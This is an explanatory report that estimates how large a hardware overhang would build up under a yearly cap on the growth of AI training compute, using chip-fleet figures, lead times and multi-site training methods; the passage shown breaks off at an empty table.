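# Hardware overhang under a cap on the growth of AI training compute

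## What a training cap limits and what it leaves growing

A training-compute growth cap limits how much larger the biggest permitted AI training run may be each year. Companies may still buy chips, build data centres and run finished models for paying customers, so the stock of hardware can grow much faster than the permitted runs. The surplus is usually called *hardware overhang*. It is installed computing capacity that a developer could quickly use for larger training runs, or for faster AI research, if governments lifted the rule or the developer broke it. Opponents of slowing AI down often cite overhang as a reason not to restrict training. Whether it is a good reason depends on quantities that people can estimate at least roughly, starting with how the chips are used.

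### Training, post-training and inference

Developers count the computation that goes into a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Language models usually go through two stages of training. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in a batch of text, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the errors. This repeats, batch by batch, through trillions of words. Post-training turns this base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an update makes the better kinds of attempt more likely.

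Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do work. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats training as building abilities that all uses of a model share, while each use requires more computation for inference. In practice, training by reinforcement learning also includes a great deal of inference, because the model has to generate attempts at a task before they can be scored. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a forecasting group, notes that a company under a compute rule could pay an outside firm to generate these attempts, or other synthetic training data, and send back the results. Anyone who writes a training cap has to decide whether that computation counts.

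Training is hard to separate from other uses by looking at the hardware, because developers do research, training and inference on the same fleets of AI chips, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. In the economist Li Gan's model of a frontier lab, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), serving customers, improving capabilities and doing safety research all "compete for the same chips". OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference in 2025 and the rest for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Whole data centres can also move from one developer to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a site that its rival xAI had been using, with the capacity of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

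Much of the compute used for AI research and development (R&D) never goes into a final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explaining that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a long and costly run. A cap on the largest run does not limit how many experiments a lab can perform below that size.

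### The 0.2 OOM proposal

An early and very plain version of the growth cap comes from Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Humanity, Nardo proposed, should hold the growth of training runs below 0.2 OOM a year from 2020 until 2050. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so 0.2 OOM a year means growth of about 58% a year, a doubling every 18 months or so and a factor of 100 per decade. Nardo took the largest run of 2022 to be about 10²⁴ FLOP and drew the limit from there:

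log₁₀ (training FLOP of any model) < 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

For 2026 the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nardo estimated the actual growth of training runs at about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at 0.7 for frontier language models since 2020, a fivefold increase every year.

Nardo modelled the proposal on the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement. Nardo wanted a single number that people could support even if they disagreed about the reasons for it and the policies to achieve it, so the post offers neither. It does suggest how to measure a training run. The total includes the FLOP used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the base model. If developers join several models into one system, the FLOP of all the parts count. If somebody finds a method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, a model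 trained with that method counts as ten times its raw FLOP. Algorithmic progress would therefore count against the cap, and a regulator would need an agreed way to measure it. A cap on raw FLOP is easier to check, but it doesn't limit algorithmic progress.

The industry had already overshot the target when it was proposed. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the post, having trained it with an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the formula would not have allowed a training run of that size until March 2029. Nardo acknowledged this and described the target as an effective moratorium on anything beyond GPT-4 until then. Several commenters on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* were unconvinced. One argued that the limit had to start from the current frontier, since otherwise every developer without a model comparable to GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status for six years. Another asked why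 the limit should rise on a schedule at all, when climate targets contain no permitted increase per decade, and preferred a moratorium until researchers understood the systems better. Nardo defended the 2022 starting point by arguing that a limit fixed on the day of negotiation rewards whoever delays the negotiation.

That defence has some force, but the starting point has become less plausible each year. The largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is some 80 times the formula's limit for 2026, and the formula would not permit it until the middle of 2035. A government that adopted a growth cap today would presumably start close to the current frontier. A higher starting point would raise the whole line without changing its slope. The starting level determines how much capacity the rule holds back on the first day, and the slope determines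 how quickly that amount changes afterwards.

### Growth caps, ceilings and pauses

A fixed ceiling keeps the largest permitted training run at the same size, while a growth cap lets it grow every year. If a growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year started at the size of today's largest run, the largest permitted run would be ten times larger after five years. If the trend of 0.7 OOM a year continued instead, the largest run would be about 3,000 times larger, or roughly 300 times the size the cap allows.

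Unlike a cap, a full pause stops work on more capable models whatever the size of the training run, though in AI policy debates "pause" often means only a temporary ceiling on large runs. Full pauses are under active discussion. In July 2026, employees of the leading labs published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "pace" frontier AI (Fortune, 2026). In reply, the AI Futures Project proposed, as its simplest option, that companies use their compute only for inference for outside customers and leave the rest idle. Even then, the group expects that engineers would keep making inference more efficient and that companies might generate data during the pause for later training.

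Chips also keep arriving during a pause, so in Gan's analysis a lab that resumes can retrace its original path with a smaller share of its compute. If the lab waits τ months while its compute grows at rate G, the share it needs is multiplied by e^(−Gτ). In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and a lab at full speed uses half of it for capability research. After a year's wait the lab has four times the compute, so one eighth of it is enough. Gan prefers a policy in which the lab follows the old path at the old speed and uses the freed compute for safety research, but a lab without that obligation could use it to go faster.

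### Two meanings of "overhang"

Writers use "overhang" for quite different situations. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, found no agreed definition and recommended either avoiding the term or defining it with every use.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term in its older sense, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software for one. As soon as one such system exists, there are probably a great many. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used the phrase in a similar sense when discussing how abruptly advanced AI might arrive. There may also be a historical example in AI training. Epoch AI suggests, as one plausible account, that machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2018 were small relative to the computing power available, and that training runs grew quickly once developers realised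 that deep learning worked better at larger scale.

Under a training cap, developers have the chips and know how to train a larger model on them, but a rule forbids it. *Taboo "compute overhang"* proposes a similar definition of the term, the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This sense applies to growth caps, and it is easier to work with than one that depends on a software breakthrough, because nobody knows how far off a breakthrough is. A rule has a text and usually a date, so an analyst can ask how large a run it is preventing and what would allow that run to go ahead. A reply to the post warns that forecasts depend on how much hardware one lab could use, and that the world's total supply is of little help in making them.

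The two situations can occur in sequence. If a developer trains a much stronger model after a cap ends, the inference fleet that grew during the cap can immediately run many copies of it, much as in AI Impacts' scenario.

### The worry about a growth cap

If a cap holds for several years while the fleet keeps growing, and then expires, is repealed by a government, or is secretly broken by a company or state, the developer that moves first will not have to wait for new chips. It could go in a single step to a training run many times larger than any before it, skipping the intermediate models from which safety researchers, regulators and others would have learned. ESRogs, a commenter on Nardo's post, raised an early version of this worry, arguing that the limit should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.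 "Otherwise you have a constant large compute overhang", ESRogs wrote, and it becomes relatively easy for someone somewhere to rush ahead and build something much better than the state of the art.

Another reader replied that doubling every 18 months, or growing by 58% a year, is already slightly faster than Moore's law, and ESRogs accepted the point. On present figures that concession looks premature, because Moore's law concerns the individual chip, and the total stock of computing power also depends on how many chips people buy. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, a little slower than the cap. But buyers have been spending far more each year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the stock triples each year while the permitted run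 grows by 58%, the ratio of the stock to the run nearly doubles every year. ESRogs had described such a period, in which AI goes from a small share of all computing to a large one and outgrows Moore's law. The overhang would be "constant" only once spending levelled off. Until then it would widen, unless the cap led people to buy fewer chips, which is possible, since training is one of the reasons they buy them.

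None of this settles whether a cap is a bad idea. A further reply to ESRogs held that it may be easier to stop defectors from exploiting an overhang than to solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) on a very short timescale. ESRogs leaned towards a compromise, in which the limit rises more slowly than the current trend but fast enough to close the gap over time. Choosing between these positions takes numbers, and the order in which one looks for them is important, because an early answer can make a later question moot. A vast fleet that nobody could turn to a single training run, for example, poses little danger of a sudden jump in the size of runs. For any particular cap, an assessor has to ask:

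1. How large is the *compute gap*, the ratio between the largest run that the installed fleet could support and the largest run that the cap permits?
2. How much of that fleet could one developer turn to a single run, and how soon?
3. How much more capable would the resulting model be than the models that the cap allows?
4. When governments have lifted comparable restrictions, or idle capacity has come into use, did a jump follow?
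5. Could the fleet speed up AI research, with AI systems doing the work, even if every training run stayed under the limit?
6. How is the cap likely to end, and would a gradual end make the jump smaller?
7. Given those answers, would it be better to limit the hardware as well?

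## How to estimate the gap between installed chips and permitted training

To size the overhang, start with an imaginary training run. Every AI chip in every working data centre, including the ones that now answer chatbot requests or choose which adverts people see, works on a single model for a few months. Nobody plans to do this. But the exercise expresses the world's stock of hardware in FLOP, the same unit as the cap, so an analyst can divide one by the other. The size of the run is the product of four numbers:

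largest possible run = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Chips are counted in H100-equivalents (H100e) because physical chips differ too much to be added together directly. In Epoch AI's data, an H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15 of an H100. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3, according to the notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training program gets in practice. It is well below one, largely because chips have to wait for data from memory or other chips.

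### The gap before any cap

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. New chips take time to install, and if they start work one quarter after the sale, about 16 million were running. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. With a utilisation of 35% and a run of 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, the formula gives:

16,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

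In 100 days, the whole fleet could do about 100 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4, so the compute gap was already two orders of magnitude with no cap in force. A run of Grok 4's size would occupy about 165,000 H100 equivalents, or 1% of the fleet, for those 100 days.

The utilisation and run length are conventions more than measurements. In a similar illustrative calculation, Epoch AI used 30% utilisation and a two-month run, which would lower the gap by about 0.3 OOM. The chip count is also uncertain, because most of the ranges in *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, or a little under 0.2 OOM. An estimate made this way is accurate to a few tenths of an OOM.

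### Updating the figures

The world's AI computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026. Multiplying the 16 million H100e by 2.6 gives about 42 million running at the end of 2026, which could perform 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a 100-day run.

Electric power provides a rough check on the 42 million. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The five largest hold about 4.9 million H100e on 4.4 gigawatts, or 1,100 H100e per megawatt. At that density, all 99 sites would hold about 17 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites tracked in September covered 44% of the world's AI compute. Dividing 17 million by 0.44 gives just under 40 million for the world. That is probably too high, because smaller and older sites have less efficient chips and because the 13 sites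 added since September must have raised the coverage. Still, a figure above 30 million seems safe, and the difference between 30 and 42 million is only 0.15 OOM.

The size of the largest training run is harder to update. Grok 4, from mid-2025, is still the largest run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate, and the gap measured against it has widened to 2.4 OOM. But the leading companies no longer publish the figures outsiders would need to estimate their runs, and Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. If the largest undisclosed runs have followed the trend of 0.7 OOM a year, the largest run would reach about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, and the gap would be only 1.4 OOM.

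The true figure is probably between 1.4 and 2.4. The five-year example starts at 2 because that value is within the range and the 2025 figures behind it are better documented. Changing the starting value shifts every later compute gap by the same amount.

### Five years under a cap

Suppose a government caps the largest training run at the present frontier, then raises the cap by 0.2 OOM a year for five years. The fleet keeps growing at 0.4 to 0.5 OOM a year. The lower rate matches the growth in quarterly chip sales, which Epoch AI puts at 2.5-fold a year, and is close to the fleet's latest growth rate. The upper rate is roughly the tripling of the stock in 2025. Without the cap, training runs would have grown by 0.7 OOM a year.

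Because everything is in orders of magnitude, the calculation needs only addition and multiplication. Let G be the gap at the start, T the number of years, f the growth of the fleet, c the growth that the cap allows and r the growth of training runs without a cap:

compute gap with the cap = G + T × (f − c)

compute gap without the cap = G + T × (f − r)

shortfall = T × (r − c)

| | At the start | After five years |
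|---|---|---|
| Largest run the fleet could support | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5 × 10³⁰ to 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Largest run the cap permits | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Largest run without the cap | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Compute gap with the cap | 2.0 OOM | 3.0 to 3.5 OOM |
| Compute gap without the cap | 2.0 OOM | 0.5 to 1.0 OOM |
| Shortfall | 0 | 2.5 OOM |

At the end of the fifth year, the fleet of installed chips could support a training run 1,000 to 3,000 times larger than the cap allows. Without the cap, the gap would have narrowed, because training runs have been growing faster than the fleet.

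### Why the shortfall is smaller than the gap

The shortfall compares the permitted run with the run that would have taken place without the cap, which would never have used every chip in the world. In the example, it would have used between a tenth and a third of them. The remaining 0.5 to 1.0 OOM comes from chips that would have been in other uses anyway, such as serving customers, ranking posts on social networks or running other developers' workloads. The compute gap under the cap is the shortfall plus this remainder.

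When the cap ends, a developer cannot use more chips than exist. It is also unlikely to pay for a larger run than it would have reached without the cap, because using the whole fleet would still be expensive and other people would still want the chips. The smaller of the compute gap and the shortfall therefore limits a return to trend. With a compute gap of at least 3.0 OOM and a shortfall of 2.5 OOM, the limit is the shortfall, a factor of about 300. A government that took over private data centres in a race with a rival might go beyond the trend, and the compute gap is the better guide for that case.

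Even 2.5 OOM may be too high, because it assumes that uncapped training would have kept growing fivefold every year. Training runs can outgrow the fleet only while developers keep taking a larger share of it. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's stock triples. Within five years they would be using about 80% of it, and after that their growth could not exceed the fleet's. If training would have grown at 0.7 OOM a year for two more years and then at the fleet's rate for three, the shortfall would be 1.6 to 1.9 OOM, a factor of 40 to 80 instead of 300.

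### Whether a cap would slow chip production

All of this assumes that people keep buying chips at the same pace under a cap, which critics of the overhang argument deny. They argue that the companies that train frontier models are among the chip industry's most important customers, and will order less if a rule stops them from scaling up. A chip maker that expects fewer orders will spend less on new designs and production lines. The critics also point to the shortages of the boom years. If manufacturers were too cautious to meet demand even then, they would surely be more cautious after losing part of it. The effect should grow with the length of the cap, because AI companies seem unlikely to keep raising their spending at a steady exponential rate through ten years of restriction.

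Defenders of the argument reply that the shortages have other explanations. Physical limits restrict how fast anyone can build a factory, and a company with little competition can earn more by producing less than the market would take. Nvidia built its business selling graphics cards for video games, long before frontier labs existed. During a cap, people would also keep using existing models and would want more chips to run them.

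Games explain how the industry got started, but they explain little of the fleet Epoch AI counts, which consists of dedicated AI chips. Inference matters far more. A run like Grok 4 takes up about 1% of the fleet, so a rule against larger runs would directly remove only a small part of the demand for chips. The indirect effect could be larger. Labs and cloud companies buy chips partly because they expect better models to bring in more customers next year, and a cap would make that less certain. The size of this effect depends on how much models would still improve under the cap.

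### Demand for inference

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026) estimates how much text the world's AI chips could produce. It models how fast Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, could run on the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's supply. The estimates range from 500 million tokens (word fragments) a second for the very long inputs that AI agents work with to 20 billion for ordinary requests. The paper puts demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The growth rates matter more for the future of the fleet, with demand growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold.

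This doesn't show that demand for chips is growing tenfold. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and a small model needs far less hardware per token than a large one. Companies also keep finding ways to serve the same quality with less computation. Prices and shortages are stronger evidence of growing demand. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying Anthropic customers running into usage limits and outages because the company had too few servers. In November, demand for chips was still outstripping supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

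This weakens the case that a cap would quickly slow production. When buyers are queueing for chips and a lab cancels a training order, another buyer takes the chips and the queue gets shorter. Total sales begin to fall only after the queue has gone. At present, only a large and lasting drop in demand would clear the queue, although over five years it could also disappear for reasons unrelated to a cap.

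### Capital spending and the fall in AI shares

The hyperscalers, the few companies that own most of the data centres, are still spending more each quarter. Four of them spent almost $172 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That was 77% more than a year earlier and more than the same four spent in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which measures spending somewhat differently, projected $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027.

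These figures fit the growth in chip sales quite well. If spending rises by 70% a year and each dollar buys 49% more computing power, the total computing power sold should grow by a factor of 1.7 × 1.49, or 2.5, each year. It is less clear that spending could keep growing at that rate throughout a five-year cap. Starting from $770 billion in 2026, it would exceed $6 trillion in 2030, roughly 6% of the world's present output. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that existing trends could continue until 2030, and lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons they might not. A training cap is itself tight regulation, so its supporters can fairly argue that the projection doesn't apply under a cap.

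Much of the money now has to come from lenders. According to Epoch AI, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Lenders seemed willing at the time. Campbell Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion for Google chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the financing if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without such a promise, at 8.5% interest. Hutcheson concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

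The PHLX index of chip stocks then lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. A two-month fall in share prices is weak evidence about chip deliveries in 2030, but it makes spending growth of 70% a year a less safe assumption, particularly now that the buyers depend more on outside money.

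### Lead times

A cap or a stock market fall would not immediately affect the chip fleet, because companies order chips and start buildings long before they need them. The chips for Anthropic's lease arrive in about 16 stages, with about $24 billion paid out by the summer of 2027. Anthropic owes the rent regardless of any legal limit on training.

How long a lab has to wait depends on how much compute it wants. Epoch AI gives these rough estimates:

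| What a lab has to wait for | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

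Overall, each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the wait for it. On the mid-2025 spending trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030, and the longer waits push that date to about 2035. However, xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Others might do the same with enough money and political will, but nobody has yet shown that a chip factory can be built that fast.

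Because of lead times, the fleet would keep growing for about the first two years of a training cap, almost regardless of the rule, on orders that companies have already placed. If the cap did eventually slow construction, a developer that wanted to return to the old trend after repeal would have to wait for new data centres, and perhaps for new factories. Slower chip production would therefore be a real safety benefit, but it would arrive late in a five-year cap.

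### The gap with a slower fleet

If the fleet grows only half as fast, at 0.2 to 0.25 OOM a year, the compute gap after five years is 2.0 to 2.25 OOM. This is about where it started, because the fleet and the permitted run have grown at nearly the same pace. If the fleet does not grow at all, the gap shrinks to 1.0 OOM over the same period.

| The fleet during the cap | Total growth in five years | Compute gap at the end |
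|---|---|---|
| Grows at the recent rate | 100 to 300 times | 3.0 to 3.5 OOM |
| Grows half as fast | 10 to 18 times | 2.0 to 2.25 OOM |
| Grows at the recent rate for two years, then stops | 6 to 10 times | 1.8 to 2.0 OOM |
| Stays flat | None | 1.0 OOM |

Installed computing power would grow at half its recent rate if spending on chips simply stopped growing. Chip makers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025. If buyers spent the same amount in each of the next five years, and a dollar continued to buy 49% more computing power each year, the total ever sold would rise from 20 million to about 277 million, or by 0.23 OOM a year. To make the gap much smaller than it was at the start, a cap would have to push spending well below its 2025 level. A flat fleet is a more extreme case, in which buyers would only replace worn-out chips.

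The dispute over chip demand is about whether a training cap would only stop spending on chips from rising or would make it collapse. The evidence on inference makes a collapse look unlikely. It seems quite possible that spending will stop growing, with or without a cap, and that would be enough to keep the gap near 2 orders of magnitude.

The cause of a slowdown also matters. If the cap causes it, the run that would have happened without the cap is as large as before, so the shortfall is still 2.5 OOM, but the chips for that run do not exist. The fleet then limits the return toward trend to between 2.0 and 2.25 OOM in the half-speed case and 1.0 OOM in the flat case. If a financial crash causes the slowdown, training runs would have been smaller even without the cap. With a flat fleet, no run could have exceeded 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times what the cap permits in its fifth year, so the shortfall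 is at most 1.0 OOM.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count chips that companies have bought but not yet switched on. If installation takes two quarters instead of one, the number running at the end of 2025 drops from 16 million H100e to 12 million. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. But Epoch AI notes that chip sellers may book a sale before the cloud company receives the chips. Counting chips sold instead of chips running overstates the gap by 0.1 to 0.2 OOM.

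Mixing number formats causes a slightly larger error. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, rates chips by multiplying their speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits. It rates the H100 at about 15,800, which gives roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits and 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds to convert other chips into H100e. Using the 8-bit speed in the formula too doubles the possible run and adds 0.3 OOM to the gap. This is legitimate if the run would use 8-bit arithmetic throughout, and major labs now use it for at least some of their training. It is wrong to use different speeds for successive estimates and report the resulting difference as growth.

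Errors in the growth rate matter more because they compound every year. Sales are the chips added in a quarter, and the stock is all the chips added so far. The two grow at the same rate only if sales have grown steadily for a long time, but sales growth has been uneven. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but cannot rule out a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. After a slowdown, the stock grows faster than sales for a while. Even if sales stayed at 13 million H100e a year, the total sold would more than quadruple in five years. Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022 includes the 2023 surge. Projecting it forward gives a gap of 3.6 OOM after five years, compared with 3.0 at the current growth rate of sales.

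Growth figures for inference can also mislead. *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which have improved faster than arithmetic performance. The formula for a training run uses the 2.6-fold figure.

The cap causes only part of the gap, and attributing all of it to the cap is the most misleading error. After five years, the world's chips would support a run 1,000 to 3,000 times larger than the law allows, but at the end of 2025, when no law applied, they could already support one 100 times larger than Grok 4. The cap's contribution is the gap after five years with the cap minus the gap there would have been without it. That difference is 2.5 OOM, equal to the shortfall, whatever growth rate one assumes for the fleet, provided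 that the fleet grows equally in both cases and is large enough for the uncapped run. Subtracting the starting gap instead gives 1.0 to 1.5 OOM, which is how much the gap widens under the cap. This understates the cap's effect, because without the cap the gap would have narrowed.

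## How much of the fleet could be turned to one training run

No developer controls all the world's AI chips, and most of the chips are already in use. The *convertible share* is the fraction of the installed fleet that one developer could turn to a single training run within a stated time. The share is larger over two years than over two weeks, because a developer with two years can lay cables between data centres and wait for other people's contracts to run out. A share of 10% reduces the compute gap by 1.0 OOM, and a share of 1% reduces it by 2.0 OOM.

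### Chips built for inference

Chip design currently makes little difference to how much of the fleet one training run could use, because most of the fleet is general-purpose AI chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) judged whether an unfamiliar chip was suitable for large-scale training by checking whether it supported the usual number formats, had circuits for multiplying matrices, had fast memory, and had already been used to train a notable model.

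Inference and training favour somewhat different chips. In inference, a language model generates one token at a time, and the chip must reread the model's parameters from memory for each one. Speed therefore usually depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens of existing text at once and does far more arithmetic for each parameter it reads. Thousands of chips then have to combine their results, so the links between them matter more.

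Google now makes separate chips for training and inference because their needs are diverging, according to Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs*. The inference chip, TPU 8i, has memory bandwidth of about 8.6 terabytes a second, against 6.5 for the training chip, TPU 8t, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. TPU 8i's peak arithmetic speed is only 20% lower than TPU 8t's. The network is probably a bigger obstacle to training on it. Tom's Hardware reported that Google can link 134,000 of the training chips in one data centre and more than a million across several sites, while the inference chips use a different layout. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* recommends the inference chip for post-training as well as for serving customers.

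Google quotes both speeds for 4-bit arithmetic. Training adds up many tiny corrections, and 4-bit numbers are too coarse to register many of them, so developers mostly train with 8 or 16 bits. Using a chip's 4-bit speed in the formula therefore overstates what the chip can contribute to training.

Some hardware is more specialised still. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack holds 256 "language processing units" and is the company's first AI system not centred on GPUs, according to the market research firm ABI Research. The consultancy Deloitte forecast sales of over $50 billion for inference-optimised chips in 2026, against $200 billion or more for general-purpose AI chips. If a fifth of the fleet were useless for training, the compute gap would shrink by only 0.1 OOM. That share could rise under a five-year cap, because a company that is not allowed to train larger models has more reason to buy chips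 that are good only at inference. Even if half the fleet became unsuitable, the gap would shrink by just 0.3 OOM.

### One site or many

The largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates that it holds 1.475 million H100e. That is 3.5% of the 42 million H100e running at the end of 2026. By the formula used for the whole fleet, Colossus 2 could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nine times the largest known run. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is second, with about 1.02 million H100e.

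The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, but the fleet has grown almost as fast. At the end of 2025 the largest site held 470,000 H100e, about 3% of the fleet at the time. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100e at its Hyperion site by January 2028, which would be between 3% and 4% of the fleet if the fleet keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

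To use more than that, a developer has to train across several sites. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each site holds a copy of the model, processes its part of a batch and exchanges the resulting corrections with the other sites before the next step begins. According to *Agora* (2026), a proposal for training over the internet, chips exchange data at hundreds of gigabytes a second within a server and at tens of gigabytes a second between servers. Conventional training depends on these fast links, as well as on identical chips and a stable pool of hardware. Spare chips scattered across a company's data centres may have none of these.

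Fast links between sites are affordable, however. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyses a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, as large as the imaginary run on the whole 2025 fleet, using 23 purpose-built sites and 4,800 km of fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which takes about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the sites must complete an update every 4.8 seconds. Exchanging the corrections over links of 6 petabits a second takes about 0.22 seconds, including 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel through the fibre. Communication would therefore add at most 5% to the training time. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

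Companies have already split single training runs across data centres on a smaller scale. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, half of them near Chicago and half in Virginia, 1,000 km away, and kept 96% of the speed of a single site. OpenAI and Google used several data centres to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), although they have not published the distances between the sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fibre network that lets sites in different states work on one job. The first two sites on that network together held about 1.2 million H100e by mid-2026.

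Where nobody has laid such cables, a method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic. Each of M sites trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps without contact, then reports how far its parameters (θ) have moved. A coordinating program averages the changes and uses the result to update the shared model:

average change = (1/M) × Σ (θ before − θ after, at each site)

If the sites communicate every 500 steps instead of every step, they exchange 500 times less data, with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

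*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a training method that does not wait for slow or broken sites. It matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters and worked with two generations of Google chips in the same run. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, it did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can roughly provide.

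These models are tiny by frontier standards, and the million chips existed only in simulation. Earlier DiLoCo results were also less favourable. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and if that trend continued, using 23 sites would be like losing nearly half, or 0.3 OOM. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, October 2026) reported a test in harder conditions, using three public supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart, one with Nvidia chips and two with AMD chips. The run worked, but the paper called the method "operational rather than competitive". The small model it trained finished with a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for a model trained in one place. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.)

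A company with its own fast links would probably lose a few per cent by spreading a run over several sites, and a developer relying on existing connections might lose up to half. Both losses are small compared with the effect of not controlling the chips.

### Who owns and who uses the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from these companies and others. Epoch AI estimates how much the five largest US developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025:

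| Developer | H100e in use | 90% range | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
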